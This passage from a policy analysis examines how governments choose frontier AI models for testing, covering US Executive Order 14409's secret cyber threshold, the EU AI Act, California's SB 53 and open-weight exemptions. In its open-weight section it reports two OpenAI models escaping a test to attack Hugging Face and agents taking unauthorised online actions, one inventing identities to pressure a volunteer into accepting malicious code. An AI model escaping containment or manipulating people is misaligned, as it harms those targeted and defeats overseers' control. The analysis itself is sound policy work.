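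Random sampling is a good way to check whether the ranking is missing dangerous models, though a poor way to find them. If one in twenty of the low-ranked models were dangerous, ten random tests would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The results become more informative as tests accumulate over time. The Global Risk Index fully assessed 57 tools and left 1,074 without a full assessment. It graded 23% of the 57 red, but the team chose those tools deliberately, so that figure can't be used as an estimate for the rest. If experts assessed 30 of the remaining tools at random and graded none red, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the 1,074 would be graded red. Sampling also makes it harder for a developer to avoid testing by keeping a model just below the score it thinks the evaluator uses as a cutoff.

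## Setting an official threshold for testing

A ranking has no fixed cutoff. How far down the list a team gets depends on which other models are on it and how much staff time is free, so the same model could miss testing in a busy month and get it in a quiet one. An official threshold applies to each model separately, regardless of how many others cross it. A threshold suits a law better, because it would be odd for a company's legal duties to depend on how busy the testers were.

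A threshold creates its own unfairness, since two nearly identical models get different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of it. When the threshold is a test score, chance adds to the unfairness. With the 28-point margin of error that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model whose true ability was 14 points below the threshold would still score above it about one time in six. With the 108-point margin of a 40-task test, it would do so about two times in five.

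### The American order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases its threshold on cyber capability alone. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director makes the determination after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity) and the president's science adviser.

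The wording leaves it unclear whether this determination sets the threshold, identifies the models above it, or both. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads it as designating models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both. CAISI has no role of its own, and its parent agency, NIST, is mentioned only as the channel through which the lead agencies consult the Commerce Department.

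The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. In the White House text, the 30 days come before the partners' access, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government could therefore see a model well before the public does.

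The order states that it creates no power to require a licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that risks could go unexamined if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

### From the May draft to the June interventions

Alarm over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview led to the order. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use. A draft order was ready to sign by 21 May, but Trump cancelled the ceremony because he thought the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

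Accounts differ on how much tougher that draft was, but agree that the review was cut from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's review as mandatory and says the draft included formal powers to evaluate models. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared the signed order with the leaked draft and found them almost identical, apart from the length of a "voluntary" review. The second account is somewhat more convincing because it draws on the leaked text.

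White House officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI published findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the pause either was brief or did not apply to every model.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its directive of 12 June relied on export controls rather than the order. Export controls limit the technology that companies can supply to foreigners, so the directive covered only foreign nationals. However, it led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone.

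Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique was to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws, and a demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known. This account comes from the company with the most to lose from the directive. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

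Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported reactions to the directive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the government was singling out Anthropic or showing "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government let both models return after working with Anthropic to strengthen their security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

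The directive was a response to a reported failure of safeguards, but the order's benchmark measures capability. A developer that followed the order in full could therefore still receive a directive like this one.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The general release followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps add up to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI agreed to the request, and there is no public evidence of an explicit threat. But it had just seen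 a rival lose two products overnight, so its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish it.

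The public knows the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. According to the article, the models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of access, and the developer's employees may face limits on using them. If so, the review would briefly cover internal use of unreleased models, which many other proposals overlook.

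The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the government's index of these records. One is a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. The index lists no model names, but the government was evidently clearing partners more than a month before it finished the rules for doing so.

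Vague definitions are a common complaint. Nolan's source says that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear meaning in the framework. If "state-of-the-art" means the best model, only one or two would qualify at a time, but if it means any model within a year of the best, dozens could. A small developer outside the briefings can't tell which reading applies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that such companies may have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. Some also fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the document published.

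Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework will change as the technology does, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right. Publishing the benchmark could reveal which attacks the NSA worries about, and would make it as easy to game as UK AISI's tests would be if published. Neither risk applies to describing who reviews a model, for how long and with what right to object. Expected changes to the framework are also a weak reason for secrecy, since governments can publish revised rules.

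The government's reason for withholding the framework has also changed. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. In August a White House official defended withholding it by saying that "unclassified" did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government cited "grave damage" to national security and used an exemption that protects only classified information. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless officials classified all or part of the framework in between.

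The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no outside expert could catch it. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. There are currently no criteria for trusted partners, and the proposal would have NIST publish them.

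This would make the assessors independent of the developers, but less clearly independent of the government. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to say that the NSA's benchmark is poor. They could still catch technical errors, though the added step would take up some of a 30-day review.

Others want the work moved to a different agency. Representative Lori Trahan told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026) supports the NSA, calling its cybersecurity expertise critical for dealing with the weaknesses of leading models. A division of labour appeals to some critics, perhaps because that expertise is harder to find elsewhere than the ability to run a transparent process.

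### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It sets a public threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which it presumes that a model has such capabilities and the developer must notify the Commission. The developer can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

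The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
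- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two resemble the "expected accessibility" in UK AISI's 2024 criterion, but they include a figure. The figure works better for hosted services than for downloads, because people can copy a model's weights without registering. A developer that disagrees with its designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

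When a model crosses the threshold, its developer must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office does not automatically test the model, but it can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is inadequate or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint outside experts to help. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

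The office still has to choose which models to test, because many now exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, about as many as UK AISI tested in its first two years. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would not change it and would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The package would also give the AI Office more responsibility for supervising products that developers build on their own models, which could leave staff less time to test the models themselves.

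### What each threshold misses

California adopted a third approach in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but no state agency tests the covered models.

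| | US order | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts a model over the line | Score on a cyber benchmark | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation under Annex XIII | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who decides | NSA director | Developer notifies; Commission rules on rebuttals and designations | Developer applies the rule to itself |
| What is public | The order, but not the benchmark, threshold or framework | The criteria, and by law a list of covered models | The full rule |
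| Harms in view | Cyberattacks | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Incidents that kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage |
| Consequence | Developer may offer early access | Developer must test and reduce risks; AI Office may test too | Developer must publish safety information and report incidents |

The American benchmark would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking. The reported definition refers to national security risks in general, so the framework may be wider than the order, but the order provides no measure of biological capability. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* finds that the leaked details leave out many core safety concerns. The EU and Californian laws cover more kinds of harm, but they use compute to identify models, and compute is a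 poor guide to any particular skill. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, while DeepSeek-V3, which mostly outscored it in DeepSeek's tests, is below both.

A developer can stay just under a public compute threshold with very little loss in model performance. By the formula given earlier (six times parameters times tokens), a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Stopping at 16 trillion would keep the total to 9.6 × 10^24 and, by Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects accuracy, lower a test score of 50% to about 49.7%. Honest mistakes can also put a model's reported compute below the threshold, because the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in compute estimates. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 might actually have used 1.17 × 10^25.

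The Commission could still designate either model, which makes the EU's threshold harder to exploit than California's. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and the duty to notify applies only to models that meet the threshold.

A secret capability threshold is harder for developers to stay just below, but each time they ask about a model, they learn whether it is above or below the threshold. A company that submitted several increasingly capable models could estimate the threshold fairly closely, while a company outside the process would learn nothing. A developer could also train a model to be worse at hacking. Moonshot's attempt at this with Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved a reduction of only 9.5 percentage points, but that might be enough for a model close to the threshold. Not asking for a ruling is the simplest way to avoid the American label. If the reported definition is accurate,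 publishing the model's weights would also work.

### Proposed testing laws

Several proposals would replace the voluntary American system with legal duties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would require a federal evaluation of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of which models are covered, but Congress would have to approve it. The approval requirement protects developers from arbitrary changes, but Congress may be too slow to keep up with advances in training methods.

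The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, covers only frontier models and sorts their developers by size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, all frontier developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a certificate that they follow a recognised safety framework. An independent verification organisation would judge whether the internal safety practices of very large developers are good enough. Size is easy to verify, and using it spares start-ups most of the cost, but a small company can build a dangerous model, especially by distilling a larger one.

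The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the government an explicit legal basis for actions like the one it took in June. The Center for American Progress accepts the need for a temporary power to restrict models, but wants mandatory disclosure and court review, and possibly a right for Congress to overrule a restriction.

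A federal law might also override the state ones. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could include California's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint would instead have Congress copy the main state laws, including SB 53, into federal law before overriding them. OpenAI would also strengthen CAISI, which has no role under Executive Order 14409.

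In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for frontier developers, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would benefit the established companies it is supposed to restrain. Under Amodei's proposal, oversight would begin during a model's training and internal use instead of at its release. Because there may be no finished model to test at that stage, regulators would have to base some decisions on forecasts of capability. They would also need to define how much stronger a model must be before the waiting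 period applies.

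## Whether open-weight models should be tested on the same terms

Most of these proposals assume that a developer can hold a model back or withdraw it later if testers find a problem, but a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In August 2026 the US government nevertheless left open-weight models out of its new voluntary review.

### The American exclusion

When officials previewed the framework on 4 August, they told developers that it covered only closed models. According to Axios, the document also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. That provision wouldn't by itself prevent a review before publication, because a developer could let the government test a model and then publish the weights. Open-weight models are excluded instead by the definition of a covered model.

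Executive Order 14409 contains no such exception. It calls for a benchmark of the cyber capabilities of "AI models" and lets developers ask about any model under development. It also rules out a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "publication" describes downloadable weights at least as well as a closed service. Officials therefore narrowed the order when they wrote the framework. They probably had the discretion to do this, since the order leaves the design to them and participation is voluntary. The order may also have encouraged the exception, because it describes early access for the government and then for trusted partners, and such staged releases are more common for closed models.

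It isn't clear who persuaded whom. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had staff in the framework meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries the week before. The Treasury was one of the three departments in charge of the framework. Smaller companies had less say, since officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the administration, but the administration had favoured open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and may not have needed persuading.

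The exclusion was also provisional from the start. In July an unnamed senior White House official told reporters about "plenty of ongoing work" that might address concerns over Chinese open-source models, according to Semafor. At the August preview, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models with frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, citing Wired.

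No official announcement appears to have followed. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so officials may have admitted open models since then without telling the public. A developer would have to ask them to find out.

### Testing outside the framework

Models exempt from review before release can still be tested. CAISI, which has no formal role in the framework, tested Chinese open-weight models throughout this period. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and released a summary nine days later (CAISI, 2026). British and American agencies published joint results for Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated them on 12 August, eight days after officials announced the exclusion. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai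 launched on 14 August.

But all of these models are Chinese. An American open-weight model falls outside both the framework and CAISI's duty to assess adversary systems. CAISI can download such a model at any time, as it presumably did with gpt-oss, but it used gpt-oss only as a reference for judging Chinese models. Unless the rule has changed, the government has the least formal reason to test the American open-weight models that the administration most wants the world to use.

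The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Kimi K3's restrictive licence might disqualify it.

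Under the EU AI Act, an open-weight model with systemic risk loses its exemption, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The principle is sensible, but the Act relies on training compute to identify the dangerous models, so Llama 3.1-405B would lose the exemption while DeepSeek-V3 could keep it unless the Commission designated it.

The Act also covers foreign developers that put a model on the EU market, whether or not they want to cooperate, which in principle is a large advantage over a voluntary framework. But collecting a fine from a company with no office in Europe would be difficult, and an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

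Britain has no exemption for open-weight models because UK AISI imposes no legal duties on developers. It tests both open and closed models, often on the same tasks. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro although both were months behind the best closed models, so an open-weight model can qualify for a British test at a lower level of capability than a closed model would probably need. But the results may come later. UK AISI helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched the model, whereas it published its comparison of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

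### The case for equal treatment

In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched on UK AISI's cyber ranges. Under the August framework, an American company could train a model with the same hacking skill and publish the weights for anyone to download without first offering the government access. These decisions are hard to reconcile if the purpose is to keep such skills away from attackers.

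Defenders of the exemption can reply that testing a published open-weight model is less useful than testing an equally capable closed one, because the developer can do very little about a bad result once the weights are public. This is a good reason to spend less time on open-weight models that are already public, but it doesn't apply to unreleased models, which are the ones a review before release would cover.

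An exemption for open models could also encourage developers to publish weights just to avoid the review. The incentive is probably weak for now, because the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, while a company that sells access to a closed model would lose much of its income by giving the weights away. A company undecided between open and closed release might take more notice of what happened to Anthropic in June, since an order like that could not remove published weights from circulation.

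Testing open-weight models on the same terms as closed ones could also help their developers commercially. PYMNTS expects banks choosing a model to ask whether the government could have reviewed it, whether the developer submitted it and what changed afterwards. The developer of an exempt model would have no review to show them. The advantage is limited because, as PYMNTS adds, a federal review couldn't establish whether a model is safe inside a particular bank's payment system.

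Some critics of the exemption worry about competition from China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, as saying it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of Brookings noted in the same article that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. But Chinese companies were never likely to submit their models, so including open-weight models would mainly have delayed American open-weight models. If the framework helps Chinese developers, it is because American closed developers are asked to wait before release and Chinese developers don't have to.

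### The case for testing open models earlier

Some people would go further and test open-weight models more strictly than closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI would benefit from restrictions on these models because it sells closed models that compete with them, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

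The argument is that nobody can undo an open release, so only a test beforehand can prevent harm. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a test takes one month, and each month of delay loses benefits worth *b*. The AI model is dangerous with probability *p*, and if it is, its release does harm worth *h* each month.

If the developer of a closed model releases it at once and tests it at the same time, it can withdraw the model after a month. The expected harm from not waiting is therefore *p* × *h*. An open-weight model stays in circulation after a bad result. It continues to add harm until another developer publishes an equally capable model, *T* months after the first, since from then on attackers would have had the capability anyway. The rules for when to test before release are:

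closed model: p × h > b

open-weight model: p × h × T > b

Let *p* be 0.1, *h* be 5 and *b* be 1. The expected harm from releasing the closed model without waiting is 0.5, which is less than the loss from a month's delay, so the developer should release it and test it at the same time. If the next equally capable open-weight model is four months away, the expected harm from releasing the open model without waiting is 2, so its developer should test it first. The right time to test can therefore differ between two equally capable models. Accounting for the closed model's safeguards would widen the gap in expected harm, because they reduce harm even during the first month.

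With the same numbers, the case for stricter treatment fails if a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model within two months, because waiting is then no longer worthwhile. American developers can reasonably say they are often in this position, since Chinese companies release strong models every few months. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody waits, and the harm arrives earlier than if all had tested first. The calculation also depends on the test being accurate and the developer being willing to act on a bad result.

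Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gives some support to the idea of waiting before publishing a model's weights. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it evaluated the model with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work. The article also suggests that GLM-5.3 lent credibility to both sides of the debate. Z.ai, a developer of open models, accepted that a release could be dangerous enough to delay, but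 still published the weights two weeks later.

An article in Just Security argues for testing and restricting Chinese models in particular. It cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests. The results are useful evidence of what an ordinary user can easily get from the model, but weaker evidence for treating Chinese open-weight models differently from American ones, because anyone who downloads an American model can remove its refusals too.

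### The case for lighter treatment

The Trump administration's main argument for open models is strategic. On the day officials announced the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the Black Hat security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He was speaking with Misha Laskin, head of the American start-up Reflection AI. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan also called leading American open models strategically valuable because they could become global standards.

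American open-weight developers do trail their Chinese competitors. NIST (2025) found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% in the first nine months of 2025. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026 was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If a review delayed American open models by the full 30 days, that gap would grow by more than a third. The actual delay might be shorter, since the government wants models that are nearly ready to launch, and the developer could use the time for other preparations. Even so, a review would put the companies that chose to cooperate at a disadvantage to those that didn't.

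Both parties in Washington have supported open models. The Biden administration declined to restrict them in July 2024, when Alan Davidson, a Commerce Department official, said that "we recognize the importance of open systems", as quoted by Fortune (2024). But it based that decision on the evidence available at the time, when no open-weight model could attack a company network from start to finish.

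Cairncross also argued at Black Hat that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished making it. If he is right, the objection applies equally to closed models, which change at least as quickly. The framework is also voluntary and fits his description of what he wants instead, a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information with companies. His argument is therefore a better case against compulsory tests than for excluding open models from voluntary ones.

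Many of the remaining arguments are practical. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of open models. Another source said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese companies have little reason to care about. These arguments explain why the framework can't cover the strongest open-weight models, but not why the government should turn away an American developer that would like a review.

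Anyone can also test an open-weight model without the developer's help. For example, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from failed approaches. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one of Irregular's test suites. The best closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. The government testers UK AISI and CAISI also ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2.

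Government review is more necessary for closed models, because without it outsiders may not be able to test them fully, so it is reasonable to use some of the scarce review time on closed models first. But private testers of open-weight models don't have the NSA's classified benchmark, they choose what to study, and they can examine the weights only once everyone else can. Their work can warn people about a dangerous model sooner, but it comes too late for the developer to withhold the weights.

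The reported limits on employees' access during the review would burden small developers more. A large company can move its staff to another project, but a start-up with one model might have little else to work on. But Axios reported that companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. The objection therefore applies mainly to small companies with very capable models, and the public has as much reason to want those models tested as it does a large company's.

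Open-weight models are also useful to defenders. Huang argues that they help improve AI security, according to AskFuzz. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which later counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack. On the day of the framework preview, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The models that took these actions and those that attacked Hugging Face were all closed, so these incidents don't support singling out open ones.

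However, OpenAI had loosened its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do the same. The incident is therefore also a warning about what could happen if open-weight models reached the same level of skill. Defenders could still use open models if governments required a short review, but they would wait slightly longer for each new one.

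### Four meanings of "the same terms"

People who disagree about equal treatment often mean different things by it. It could mean using the same threshold for testing, running the same tests, running them at the same point before release, or imposing the same consequences afterwards. Current practice differs on each.

| | US framework, as reported in August 2026 | EU AI Act | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
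| Threshold | Closed models only | Same for both, once a model has systemic risk | None published; open models can qualify while behind closed ones |
| Tests | No review of open models | Same duty to test | Mostly the same capability tests |
| Timing | Closed models before release | Same duty to notify | Closed models sometimes before release, open ones often after |
| Consequences | Early access for trusted partners | Same powers, but copies stay in circulation | Advice and published findings |

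The argument from equal capability is most convincing for the testing threshold. If a certain level of hacking skill justifies a test, it does so whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. But that level has to stay fixed as the best models improve. If "state-of-the-art" in the reported American definition means close to the best model available, an open-weight model could match the skills that alarmed the government in the spring and still not qualify, because open-weight models usually trail by months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still trailed OpenAI's newest models, would be in that position if it were American. The plan to include open models once they reach "frontier-level" capabilities could leave them out for the same reason.

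A fixed level would eventually cover dozens of ordinary models unless governments raised it occasionally. They could sensibly raise it once several open-weight models have passed it and defenders have had a chance to prepare. Testers could then concentrate on skills that attackers can't yet get by downloading a model.

Open-weight and closed models can be given the same capability tests, but their safeguard tests should differ. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards but tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot hosted it. If Kimi K3's own safeguards had interfered, it would have looked weaker than it was. Once the weights are public, evaluators can also remove the model's refusals and train it on attack techniques, as a well-resourced criminal might.

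It is worth spending a lot of time trying to get round a closed model's safeguards, because attackers have to do that too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. This is useful to a company that wants to put the model in a customer-service product, but it is little help in judging what criminals could do with the model on their own machines.

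The irreversibility of releasing weights matters most for timing, and is a reason to test open-weight models earlier than closed ones. Moonshot and Z.ai have left up to two weeks between launching a model and publishing its weights, and CAISI needed no more than 22 days for its full assessment of GLM-5.2. If a developer waited three weeks after launch to publish the weights, evaluators would have almost enough time for a full assessment, and the developer could earn money from the service meanwhile. This would burden developers less than the 30-day American review, and it would work for foreign developers too, because evaluators can test a public service without an agreement. Evaluators would still depend on the developer's willingness to wait and on its hosting set-up, which limited the tests of Kimi K3.

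A bad test result can have the same consequences for open and closed models only before the open model's weights are published. Until then, either developer can delay the release or train the model further. An open developer could also offer the model only as a service. After publication, the government has to act on the people who host, buy or use the model. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered export restrictions on the developers and an official advisory against using their models.

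These measures are aimed at Chinese developers, so they would do nothing about an equally dangerous American model. A hosting rule might also push some users to run the weights themselves, where no host can watch for misuse. This is easier with GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At half a byte each, they would fit on two H200 chips. Running a model on American hardware protects users from some of the risks of Chinese AI, as Just Security acknowledges, but it doesn't protect the people those users might attack.

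## Getting access and making the results comparable

After choosing a model, an evaluator needs access that allows a fair test. Downloading the model is enough if its weights are published. Testing a closed model through its public service works much less well than testing it with the developer's help, because the service's filters hide part of what the model can do and the developer can ban accounts that probe it.

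### The American agreements

CAISI gets closed models through voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, before CAISI was renamed. The agreements gave CAISI access to "major new models" before and after public release. CAISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

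In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST says CAISI had by then renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

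Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified settings matter because a realistic test of weapons knowledge or military hacking may contain secrets that officials could not send to a company's ordinary servers.

NIST has announced no minimum testing time, no definition of a "major" model and no penalty for a developer that withholds one. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025). A developer could use the same argument to keep a model from government testers.

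However, the government can apply pressure in other ways. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic offered officials expanded early access to help end the export controls of June 2026. Because the White House has a separate 30-day review, a developer may also have to arrange two sets of tests.

### When Britain gets a model late

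UK AISI relies on goodwill too, and it has sometimes received a model late. In August 2025, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model on 25 March. Google called the release "experimental", but within days it offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published detailed safety results more than a month after the release and did not name the outside testers.

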